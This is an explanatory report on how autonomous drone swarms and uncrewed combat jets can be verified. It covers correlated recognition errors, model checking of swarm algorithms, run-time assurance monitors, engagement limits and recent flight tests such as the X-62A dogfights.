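Drones that share a recognition model won't make independent errors. In the extreme case, all fifty decisions are about similar objects and are either all right or all wrong. The chance of any error is then 1%, lower than if errors were independent, but an error means fifty wrong decisions at once. This swarm and one with independent errors both average half an error per fifty decisions, so average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. To find shared errors, testers have to show several drones the same difficult objects and record how often they are wrong together.

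Shared errors also make majority voting less reliable. If three drones each err 1% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong in about one decision in 3,400. If they always err together, the vote is wrong in one decision in 100, the same rate as a single drone.

Buying programs from different suppliers helps less than it seems. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Given a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have with independent errors. Two companies' recognition models might also make the same mistakes if both learned from the same few photographs of enemy vehicles.

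Testing can't easily rule out rare shared errors either. Suppose three programs vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour about once in 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of continuous testing would probably not reveal any joint failures. Testers who took the lack of joint failures as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

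A drone that partly fails can cause more trouble than one that crashes. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that researchers found this in a robot swarm. In the farmland mission, when a drone crashes, the others take over its cell. But a drone whose camera fails while its radio still works may keep reporting that its cell is clear, so the others don't search it.

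### Three robots that follow the rules and split up

The alpha algorithm is a well-known set of rules for keeping a swarm together. Each robot knows only whether enough other robots are within radio range, in which case it counts as connected. It has two modes, forward and coherence:

- A connected robot in forward mode keeps going.
- A robot in forward mode that loses its connection turns around and switches to coherence mode.
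- An unconnected robot in coherence mode keeps going.
- A robot in coherence mode that regains its connection turns 90 degrees in a random direction and switches back to forward mode.

These rules seem sensible because a robot that wanders off turns back towards the others. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) examined them on a five-by-five grid, where a robot that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. The radio range was one square, and two robots together were enough to stay connected.

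Three robots start in the same square. Two happen to head east and one heads west. After one step, the lone robot is two squares from the other two, so it loses its connection, turns around and heads east. The other two are still connected to each other, so they keep going east. All three move one square at a time, so the lone robot stays two squares behind forever.

This behaviour emerges from the interaction between robots, so testing one robot would never reveal it. Even a group test might miss it if the robots happened to set off in other directions. In an armed swarm, a drone trailing behind like this could miss an order to stop attacking because no other drone was close enough to pass it on.

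### Proof for a swarm of any size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio found this with model checking, a technique in which a computer checks every state a mathematical model can reach for violations of a stated rule. If it finds one, it can usually produce the sequence of events that leads to it. The number of states grows quickly with the size of the group. Their model had 423 states with one robot and 177,243 with three, and the program ran out of time with seven.

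An air force may also not know how many drones will survive to reach the target, so a proof for exactly twenty drones is of limited use. Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a "cutoff", a number of robots beyond which adding more can't change the answer. Their method compares a concrete group with an abstract model that represents a swarm of any size. The model follows one or a few robots exactly and records which states the others occupy, but not how many robots are in each. If the concrete group can reproduce the relevant behaviour of the abstract model under certain conditions, its size is a cutoff.

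The cutoff for the alpha algorithm was three robots, so the fault affects every swarm of three or more under the same assumptions. Confirming this does not require a larger test.

*Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* uses a similar approach to find how many faulty robots a swarm can tolerate. The faulty robots could get stuck in one direction, miscount their neighbours or fail to change mode. The working robots kept regaining their connections when one robot in four was faulty, whatever the size of the swarm, but not when one in three was.

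The two studies assumed different starting conditions, which is why the algorithm copes with faults in the later one but failed without any in the earlier one. In the later study, at least one robot set off in each possible direction, which excludes the start with two heading east and one west. The proofs don't contradict each other, but an engineer who read only the second might launch a swarm that can split up.

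Some swarms have no cutoff, meaning no size at which a safety check also covers every larger swarm, and the search for one may never finish. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) proved in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* that no general procedure can decide whether robots moving around a ring at their own pace are safe, though one exists for robots that move in step. They also note that handwritten proofs for such algorithms have often contained errors, which is a good reason to check the algorithms by computer.

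The robots in these studies are also much simpler than a CCA. Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that the robots are identical, and their method could not handle collision avoidance. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) later addresses groups of any size whose members combine neural networks with explicit rules. This combination is closer to the software in a modern drone, but a proof about the model still applies to the aircraft only if the model matches it.

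Model checking can also examine an attack. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) models three drones attacking one target under the control of a ground station. The model represents whether each drone has received the attack command and whether it has hit the target. Engineers could use this to check that no drone attacks before it receives the command, but not that a target identified as a tank really is one.

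### Calculating risks and looking for failures

Radio links and sensors sometimes fail, so it is often useful to know how likely the group is to break a rule. Probabilistic model checking calculates this by exploring a model in which events have probabilities.

Suppose an operator broadcasts a stop order five times to twenty drones, and each drone has a 70% chance of receiving each broadcast. The chance that a given drone misses all five is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so the chance that at least one of the twenty misses them all is about 5%. If jamming cuts reception to 30%, that chance rises to 97%. Both calculations are exact, but their usefulness depends on whether 70% or 30% is the right figure for the battlefield. They also assume that each reception is independent.

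The review *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes robots that repeat such calculations while they work, as their maps change. It also covers a framework that includes deep-learning software for perception. Groups of unknown size remain difficult to verify. Lomuscio and Pirovano note in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that no procedure can solve the general problem, though theirs can settle some cases.

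In the cloakroom study, Abeywickrama and colleagues built a probabilistic model from simulation data and used software to check about 55 properties. They found a path that put a robot in front of the fire exit at step 11 of 200. They also found that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding one another than doing their jobs, which could leave a group busy but making no progress. Using simulation data tied the model to the robots' actual behaviour, but any errors in the simulator carried over into the model.

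If the full system is too complicated for model checking, engineers can use a search program to look for failures in a simulator. The program might start with a run in which two drones pass 30 metres apart. It delays one message by half a second, and the distance shrinks to 22 metres. It keeps that delay, adds a gust of wind, and keeps making changes until the drones collide or it runs out of time. If they collide, engineers can study the sequence of events that led to the collision and correct the fault.

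This search finds rare failures much faster than random testing, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. If it produces 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, the collision rate isn't 4%, because the program was designed to cause them. To estimate a rate, engineers also need to know how often that combination of delay and wind occurs. If the search finds no failures, it may have missed some.

### AERoS and the argument for a whole swarm

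None of these methods covers everything, so an official needs an argument that combines their results. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for building a safety case for a swarm. The process is adapted from the University of York's guidance on machine learning and is intended for swarms on the ground or in the air.

AERoS sets requirements for the group as well as for each robot. In its cloakroom example, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. The swarm must have less than one high-speed collision in a day of faultless operation, and collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when communications fail in a tenth of the robots. Each trained person may monitor only 5 to 20 robots.

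For the farmland swarm, one requirement might be that no two drones attack the same vehicle, even when a tenth of the radios have failed. The process has six stages, which could treat this requirement as follows:

1. Engineers identify double attacks as a danger and describe the terrain, the drones and their sensors.
2. They turn the danger into a measurable requirement, which independent experts review.
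3. They decide which radio failures and landscapes to test, how many runs to do and what to measure.
4. They write the rules for each drone and test whether the group behaves as they want.
5. They verify the requirement with suitable methods. A damaged motor may need a physical test, while probabilistic model checking may suit the loss of messages.
6. They put the software on real drones, record how reality is likely to differ from the tests, and fly in conditions where they can shut down the whole swarm.

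Each stage adds claims and evidence to the safety case.

There is some evidence that AERoS is useful. When the Bristol researchers applied two of its requirements in their 2024 study, they found violations and could propose specific changes, such as a radio beacon to keep robots away from the fire exit. But AERoS is a guide to building an argument, and following it doesn't guarantee that the argument is correct. The 2023 paper doesn't apply the entire process to any swarm, and it doesn't cover robots that learn.

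### What combat does to the evidence

All these methods depend on assumptions about the surroundings. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's robots move on a small grid with no obstacles. One AERoS requirement is that the cloakroom swarm operate only where people carry devices that send their locations to the robots. Refugees crossing the farmland block carry no such devices, and enemy soldiers would refuse to. The drones there have to find people with their cameras, so a safety claim that relies on the devices does not hold.

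Combat can also break many radio links at once. The alpha algorithm tolerates one faulty robot in four, but a jammer can cut off half the swarm in a second. Tests in which random drones lose contact would therefore provide little evidence of how the swarm would handle an attack that isolates every drone on one side of a hill.

Deception makes the statistics even less reliable. The calculation of failure-free hours is valid only if dangerous situations are as rare in future missions as they were in the tests, and an enemy can deliberately make them more common. If a certain pattern of paint makes the software mistake a bus for a tank, testers might never encounter it in a million hours of flying, but an enemy who discovers it could paint it on every bus in the district by the next morning.

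False navigation signals could put the whole group off course without disturbing its coordination. If every drone calculates its position as 300 metres east of its true position, the drones will still keep the correct distances from one another, divide up the search area and avoid collisions. They will pass every test of group behaviour while searching the wrong ground, perhaps including a village the commander excluded.

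Testers can include some of this by having a separate team jam and deceive the swarm, and letting that team change its methods after each trial. The results will still cover only the tricks the team thought of. An approval could also state the conditions the evidence covers, such as at least fifteen of the twenty drones in contact and two independent sources agreeing on their position. Outside those conditions, the drones would hold their fire. That works for jamming, which the drones can detect, but a successful deception gives them no sign that anything is wrong.

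## Can software limits keep an unproven autopilot safe?

Nobody will fly a CCA for 3 million hours before using it, but engineers can add run-time assurance, a second program between the mission software and the aircraft's controls. A simple, verified monitor checks each command in flight, and a trusted backup takes over when a command would break a safety limit. The mission software can then issue a bad command without causing an accident, as long as engineers can define the limit exactly and the aircraft can measure how close it is to that limit.

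### How run-time assurance works

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call the unproven part the primary controller. It can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot, because the monitor needs only the aircraft's current state and the controller's commands.

Suppose a CCA's mission software steers it east, towards the edge of its assigned airspace. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

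1. The mission software requests a course and speed.
2. The monitor predicts where the request would take the aircraft, and whether the backup could still keep it inside the boundary afterwards.
3. If the backup could, the request goes through unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the backup takes over and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked beforehand, such as a level turn away from the boundary.
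5. Once the aircraft is clear, the monitor hands control back to the mission software. In some designs it waits for a person to allow this.

The backup must leave the aircraft somewhere it can remain safe. A quadcopter can land or hover, but a jet can't stop in midair, so its backup might fly it in a circle. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the monitor may need a fuel limit too.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to let engineers upgrade a control system's software while it was running. Simplex switches between a complex controller and a simple, trusted one. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown under AI control, used monitors of this general kind.

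Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when the primary controller changes. This is the best technical support for the Air Force's hope of replacing mission software without reassessing airworthiness, but it applies only to the limits the monitor enforces.

Run-time assurance also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the mission software makes a dangerous request at most once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle at most one such request in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the accident rate is at most one per million hours. By the three-over-r rule, 300 hours without a dangerous request would support the claim about the mission software, and 30,000 dangerous requests handled successfully, mostly in simulation, would support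 the claim about the monitor and backup. Each claim would have 95% confidence, so the two together would have at least 90%.

The weakness of software limits is that they assume the autopilot and the monitor fail independently. If both programs use the same position sensor, one wrong reading can cause the autopilot to make a dangerous request and also keep the monitor from detecting it.

The standards organisation ASTM first published a standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it and would reject, for instance, a compass reading of 400 degrees. The standard also requires designers to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They may use the system only where the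 monitor can detect the problem and the backup can deal with it. For example, if engineers have shown that the backup turn works at speeds up to 250 metres a second, the aircraft must not rely on it at 300.

ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller. In the example above, a controller that issued a dangerous command every hour would raise the accident rate to one in 10,000 hours, and the backup would keep interrupting the mission.

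### When must an aircraft turn back?

An aircraft can be within all its limits and already be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time. The monitor must therefore act while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

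Suppose a CCA is flying at 200 metres a second straight towards a boundary, and its backup is a level turn at 4 g, or four times the force of gravity. Part of that force holds the aircraft up, so the turn radius is:

speed² ÷ (9.81 × √(4² − 1)) = 200² ÷ (9.81 × √15) ≈ 1,050 metres

By the time the jet is flying parallel to the boundary, it has moved one turn radius closer. If half a second passes before the turn begins, the jet covers another 100 metres, so the backup must act about 1,150 metres before the boundary.

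This distance grows quickly with the jet's speed. At 400 metres a second, the turn radius is four times as large, and the backup must act about 4.4 km from the boundary. A tailwind of 20 metres a second would carry the slower jet about 180 metres farther, so a monitor that ignored the wind would let it cross the boundary. Designers can add a safety margin, but a larger margin leaves the mission software less room. In the 4 km by 5 km farmland block, only 4.6 of the 20 square kilometres are more than 1,150 metres from every edge. The slower jet's turning circle would be 2.1 km across, too wide to fit inside the short mission's one-square-kilometre area.

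### Control barrier functions

A system that switches between two controllers may flip back and forth near a limit, and each change can be abrupt. Control barrier functions enforce a limit more gently. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, by Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), describes how a computer can combine them with an ordinary control goal and studies how well they work when the real system differs from the model.

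The method begins with a function, h, that is zero or more when the aircraft is safe and negative when it isn't. For a drone approaching a boundary, h could be the distance left in metres. The monitor then requires that:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

The designer chooses a positive number, a, that limits how fast h may fall. If a is 0.1 per second, the drone may approach the boundary at up to 30 metres a second from 300 metres away, 10 from 100 metres, and 1 from 10 metres. The permitted speed falls to zero as the drone reaches the boundary, so the drone doesn't cross it.

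The computer then finds the permitted command closest to the one the mission software requested. Suppose the drone is 100 metres from the boundary and the software requests a velocity of 24 metres a second towards it and 18 metres a second along it. The closest permitted command is 10 metres a second towards the boundary and 18 along it. The drone's path bends until it runs beside the boundary, and the mission continues.

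The limit has to match what the aircraft can do. If the designer sets a to 0.3, a drone flying at 30 metres a second can wait until it is 100 metres away before slowing down, but it must then brake at 9 metres per second squared. A drone that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared will break the rule.

A better function for this drone includes its speed as well as its distance. Following an example in Hobbs and colleagues, it could be:

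h = 2 × maximum braking × distance − speed²

A drone flying at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, and h reaches zero at that distance.

For an aircraft that has to turn, h also depends on its heading. Hobbs and colleagues consider a backup that always turns the same way, say left. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs one turn radius of space. An aircraft flying parallel to the boundary needs two if the boundary is on its left, because the turn first takes it towards the boundary, and none if the boundary is on its right. Finding a suitable function is much harder for a real aircraft with many variables, so some monitors predict the backup's path during flight instead.

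### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and told him three times over the radio to recover, but the student couldn't act on the order. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the F-16 level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

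Auto GCAS compares the path of a possible recovery with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that waiting any longer would cause a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The unproven controller in this case is the pilot, whom ASTM describes as an "unassured function".

Official counts differ on how many aircraft the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that in 2022 the U.S. Air Force counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The three F-22 rescues aren't evidence about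 the F-16's system because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-22 uses a different one. No newer official count appears to be public.

AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths in crashes where a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. It says these crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. The count of rescues can't confirm the 98% figure because it leaves out jets that had the system and crashed anyway. In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the three-over-r rule, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries under similar conditions.

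Auto GCAS's developers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because, as one pilot told researchers, a single false recovery would probably cause pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that Auto GCAS should step in less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground, when an alert pilot would already have acted.

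A CCA has no pilot on board to startle, so its monitor could act earlier. But if the monitor often interrupts attacks or breaks up formations, commanders might still loosen its limits or turn it off.

Auto GCAS also doesn't activate if it detects a failure in equipment it depends on, because with a faulty navigation system it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. According to AFRL, the F-35's version relies on GPS and a terrain database. A CCA flying through GPS jamming would need another source of position data that was accurate enough, or it could lose this protection.

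The F-35 also received the technology in 2019, and *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the US Navy has tested a similar system for its older F/A-18s. This is strong evidence that software can take over a fast jet in time to save it. But the system avoids stationary ground, using one manoeuvre that pilots already know, so its record is much weaker evidence that software can keep aircraft in a formation from colliding.

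### When one aircraft's escape blocks another's

AFRL and Lockheed Martin have also developed Auto ACAS, a system to prevent mid-air collisions, which chooses among nine manoeuvres where the ground system has one. It has been slower to enter service. When the ground system had saved ten aircraft, an AFRL release still described a version combining the two as near transition.

Monitors that each protect only one aircraft can endanger the group. Suppose two CCA fly side by side towards a boundary, 300 metres apart and each pointing slightly towards the other. Each aircraft's backup controller takes the shorter turn away from the boundary, so the two turn towards each other. At 200 metres a second and 4 g, they would meet in less than three seconds. Another monitor could cancel both turns to keep the aircraft apart, but then both might cross the boundary.

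Designers could make every aircraft turn left. If both jets start together and fly identical turns, they stay 300 metres apart. If the left jet starts a second late, the gap shrinks to about 160 metres before it widens. The rule also uses more space, because a jet with the boundary on its left needs two turn radii, or 2.1 km, to turn safely. Separate altitudes would avoid both problems, provided the backup never has to climb or dive.

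ASTM wrote its standard with a single run-time assurance system in mind, but allows several if they don't compete to control the same output. Two aircraft meet that condition because each monitor controls only its own jet, but their manoeuvres can still conflict. Even within one aircraft, a ground monitor may recommend a climb while another jet is directly above. The standard requires an arbitrator to choose between conflicting recommendations, but there may be no safe manoeuvre to choose. The monitors must therefore act early enough to keep at least one safe manoeuvre available to the group as a whole.

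Barrier functions already keep small robots apart in the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers can run experiments on a real swarm. Those robots can stop and wait for one another, but a jet can't stop in flight.

Late messages make it harder to keep aircraft apart. Suppose a CCA receives its neighbour's position by radio and estimates where the neighbour is now by assuming straight flight at 200 metres a second. If the neighbour began a 4 g turn just after sending the message, the estimate is wrong by 19 metres after one second, 76 metres after two and about 460 metres after five.

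To keep the jets at least 30 metres apart with messages two seconds old, the monitor has to allow 106 metres, plus the distance it needs to react. If the messages stop, it must keep widening the gap. A jammer could then scatter a close formation without deceiving the mission software. Sensors that measure the distance to nearby aircraft directly would help, but each adds cost and can fail.

False messages can be worse than missing ones. ASTM requires the backup to use only data that has passed the necessary checks. A check would catch a neighbour that appeared to jump 900 metres in a second, but might miss a false position that drifted slowly from the true one.

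### Which engagement limits can software enforce?

A monitor can allow or block a command to fire a weapon, just as it can any other command. Even if the software can enforce limits set before launch, that does not settle whether those limits amount to human control.

| Limit | What the monitor can check | Can it enforce the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The drone's position and the weapon's predicted impact point | Yes, if both are accurate |
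| Time | A clock and the weapon's flight time | Yes |
| Number of weapons | How many each drone may still release | Yes |
| Human approval | A valid permission for this attack | Yes, but it can't tell how carefully the person looked |
| No attacks on friendly aircraft | A reply to a coded challenge | Only if the friendly aircraft replies |
| Target type | The output of recognition software | Not reliably |
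| No civilians nearby | Maps and recognition software | Only for places already on the map |

The limits on area and time have to cover the weapon as well as the drone. If permission ends 40 minutes after the drone launches and a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target, the drone must fire no later than 39 minutes and 40 seconds after launch. The monitor can check where a bomb aimed at fixed coordinates should land, but it can't guarantee where a missile will hit if the missile looks for its own target after release. False navigation signals can also defeat the area limit.

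A swarm can enforce a shared limit on the number of attacks even when messages get lost. Before launch, a commander could divide six permissions among the drones, with each permission allowing one weapon to be fired. A drone would delete its own copy of a permission before sending it to another drone. The receiving drone would accept it only once, even if the message arrived twice. If the message were lost, the swarm would have one fewer attack available and still couldn't exceed six. For the limit to hold, the mission software must not be able to issue new permissions itself.

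Software can also block any attack that nobody has approved. A monitor could enforce that rule without information on how the mission software chose its target. In the Eglin tests, the rule applied even to software trained by deep reinforcement learning, according to Aerospace America.

The main limitation of run-time assurance is that no sensor measures whether a target is lawful. A satellite receiver can measure position, and radar can measure speed and separation, with errors that engineers can estimate. But sensor readings may not capture the facts and context that determine whether a person is a combatant or whether a soldier is surrendering. A monitor could use a second recognition program to check whether a vehicle is a tank, but that program would need as much proof as the first, though it might still catch mistakes that the two don't share.

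Holding fire is usually a simple and safe backup, at least when nothing is attacking the drone or the people it protects. But the monitor needs a reliable signal for when to hold fire.

Some simpler signals help. The monitor can block an attack on any aircraft that identifies itself as friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, as the Tornado shootdown showed. The monitor can also block any weapon whose predicted impact point is within 500 metres of a school on its map. This rule protects schools that are mapped correctly, but it doesn't protect civilians in vehicles, such as refugees on a bus.

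In the farmland mission, a monitor that checked only area, time and number of weapons would allow all six to hit civilian tractors inside the block within the forty minutes.

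## What have flight tests and combat shown?

Software has flown a fighter against a human pilot, uncrewed jets have fired missiles on human orders, and small swarms have attacked soldiers in Ukraine. But in nearly all the flight tests, people had decided beforehand which aircraft was the enemy. The tests are therefore good evidence of how well software flies and follows orders, but weak evidence of how well it chooses the right target.

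They also differ in how much was real:

| Test | Under software control | Opponent or target | Who gave orders or could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | A modified F-16 | An F-16 with a human pilot | Safety pilots on board |
| US Navy patrol test, December 2025 | Two target drones | Simulated aircraft | A simulated F/A-18 |
| MQ-28 missile shot, December 2025 | One uncrewed jet | A jet-powered target drone | The crew of a radar aircraft |
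| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | A modified F-16 | A crewed T-38 trainer | Safety pilots on board |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | One CCA | A target that existed only as data | An operator |
| F-22 flight, October 2026 | One CCA | Simulated combat tasks | The F-22 pilot |

### The X-62A dogfights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, also called VISTA, to try out experimental flight software. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) used the aircraft to test whether machine learning could safely fly a fighter in close combat. In a 2020 DARPA simulator contest, a program had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but the program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator.

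AI agents flew the real jet 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL. The dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to attacks in which the two jets flew at each other nose to nose.

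Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but there were few flights. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with identical software, the three-over-r rule would support only a claim that the pilots would need to step in on fewer than one flight in seven. The software also changed so much between flights that the early ones are weak evidence about the last version flown.

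The safety pilots could not have prevented every kind of accident either. Kohler writes that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over one second apart. According to the collision guidance, a pilot's correction takes more than two seconds to have an effect, so a pilot who saw the AI turn the wrong way at that moment could not have corrected it in time. At close range, safety depended on the software, the other pilot and the rules of the exercise. The safety pilots had to step in earlier if the approach looked wrong.

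The team also tested whether the AI stayed within the jet's flight limits and obeyed rules on training, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Pentagon described this work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team had no mathematical proof that the AI would comply. Officials claimed in a DARPA video that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight, Breaking Defense reported.

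Officials have not revealed who won the dogfights. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told reporters that the question missed the purpose of the tests, which was to show that people could safely test AI in air combat, according to Defense One (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also cited classification. His first answer is reasonable for a research programme, but without the results, outsiders can't use the dogfights to claim that AI fights better than a human pilot, since an agent could have met the safety goals and still lost every fight.

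The dogfights also left out much of what makes air combat dangerous. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a US Air Force test pilot, lists four things that VISTA lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The pilot of the other F-16 was trying to win but was a partner in a planned test, so the AI did not face an enemy who might jam the jet or hide from it, and it never had to work out whether the other F-16 was hostile.

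The test pilot's paper also reports that one team took six months to train a new type of neural network and fly it on the X-62A. That pace is useful for research and is roughly what the Air Force wants for CCA. On a test range with safety pilots aboard, a team can risk discovering a new program's faults in flight. But a CCA has nobody on board to switch its program off, and it may be too far from its commander for a stop order to arrive in time.

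### From dogfights to intercepts

In April 2026, the X-62A gained one of the capabilities it had lacked. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a test programme called HAVE HEAT, in which AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, counted 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

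Intercepting an aircraft with an infrared sensor is harder than chasing one whose position the software already has, because the sensor can lose its target in cloud or pick up another warm object. The company counted completed intercepts, but without the number of attempts we can't calculate a success rate. A tougher trial would let the T-38's crew turn away without warning or fly among other aircraft that the AI had to ignore.

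A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous software within operational limits set by the user. These limits closely resemble the engagement limits a commander would set for a swarm, though Kohler does not report how often the software triggered the rules or whether they ever failed.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of tests in which control barrier functions enforced flight limits on the X-62A while a human pilot flew it. The software translated the pilot's pitch command into the g-force it would cause, then blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when necessary. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits.

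A pilot makes a good opponent for this kind of software because a pilot can look for weaknesses that random tests would miss. The tests are also more convincing because they used a real fighter, with its delays and imperfect sensors, and not just a computer model. Still, 14 successes are too few to show that failures are rare. An AI might also produce commands that no pilot would think of, so engineers would want to repeat the tests with an AI in control.

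Lockheed Martin has also flight-tested AI for evading missiles on the X-62A. Army Recognition suggests that such software could eventually help pilots of existing fighters by recommending or carrying out evasive manoeuvres they had authorised beforehand. It seems sensible to let software evade missiles without waiting for approval, because there is very little time to respond and a mistaken turn doesn't fire a weapon, though it could cause a collision.

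DARPA's follow-up to ACE, called AI Reinforcements (AIR), is moving from one specially built jet to several modified F-16s. DARPA plans to use it to study combat between groups of aircraft whose software has incomplete and uncertain information. On 16 July, DARPA (2026) announced the first results, from a flight at Eglin. According to Aerospace America, the pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took over again for the landing. The programme manager said the AI now flies under "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training.

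DARPA calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but the human here is a safety pilot in the cockpit, while a weapon's supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away. The safety pilot can feel the jet move, see outside and use controls that no jammer can block, so a good record with safety pilots is weak evidence that remote supervision works.

### The Navy's target drones and the first CCA flights

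The US Navy used cheaper aircraft, jet-powered BQM-177A drones, for its patrol test in December 2025. These drones normally imitate anti-ship missiles so that ships' crews can practise shooting at them.

Unlike the X-62A flights, the Navy's test required aircraft to coordinate with each other. Two small jets had to keep to their areas and respond to the same threat without colliding. But the commander and the enemies were simulated, so the test team could make every message about the threat as clear and timely as it wanted, and a test can show how a group handles lost messages only if it includes some.

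The US Air Force's CCA prototypes began flying in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A at the end of October. Mission software flew both types in February 2026, including the flight in which the YFQ-44A switched from one company's program to another's. The February flights mainly tested the connection between the programs. Neither the Air Force nor the companies have published scores that would show whether the mission software's requests were good tactics.

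Air Force crews have since used the aircraft separately from the makers' test teams. The Experimental Operations Unit flew several sorties with YFQ-44As at Edwards Air Force Base in April. Stassis reports that airmen from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada also practised operating the YFQ-44A as they might from a temporary base, and that the first FQ-42A arrived at Creech in September. Exercises like these help reveal problems that engineers may overlook, such as a confusing checklist or a launch procedure that takes too many people. They reveal much less about how the software behaves when an enemy interferes with it.

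### One pilot directing one uncrewed jet

Before the October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, there were two tests with an older drone, the MQ-20. In one of them, in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct the MQ-20 over the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. The demonstration was run by General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris, which installed matching radios in the two aircraft.

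A second test, in February 2026, used government autonomy software and a different pilot interface. The F-22 pilot ordered the MQ-20 to fly patrols, changed its waypoints and had it respond to simulated threats, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. A General Atomics vice president had admitted that it was very hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons. This is more convincing than the usual praise for these interfaces, because his company benefits if the job looks easy.

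The October 2026 flight used one of the aircraft the Air Force is buying, and the service will use the data to guide further software integration and testing, according to ExecutiveGov. But the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the software that performed them (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

Those details matter because high-level instructions can leave very different amounts to the software. "Attack the aircraft approaching from the north" leaves far more to it than "follow me at two kilometres." Without a published list of orders and responses, outsiders can't tell whether the demonstration showed a convenient remote control or a machine that can carry out a tactical plan, or how often the jet did something the pilot hadn't meant.

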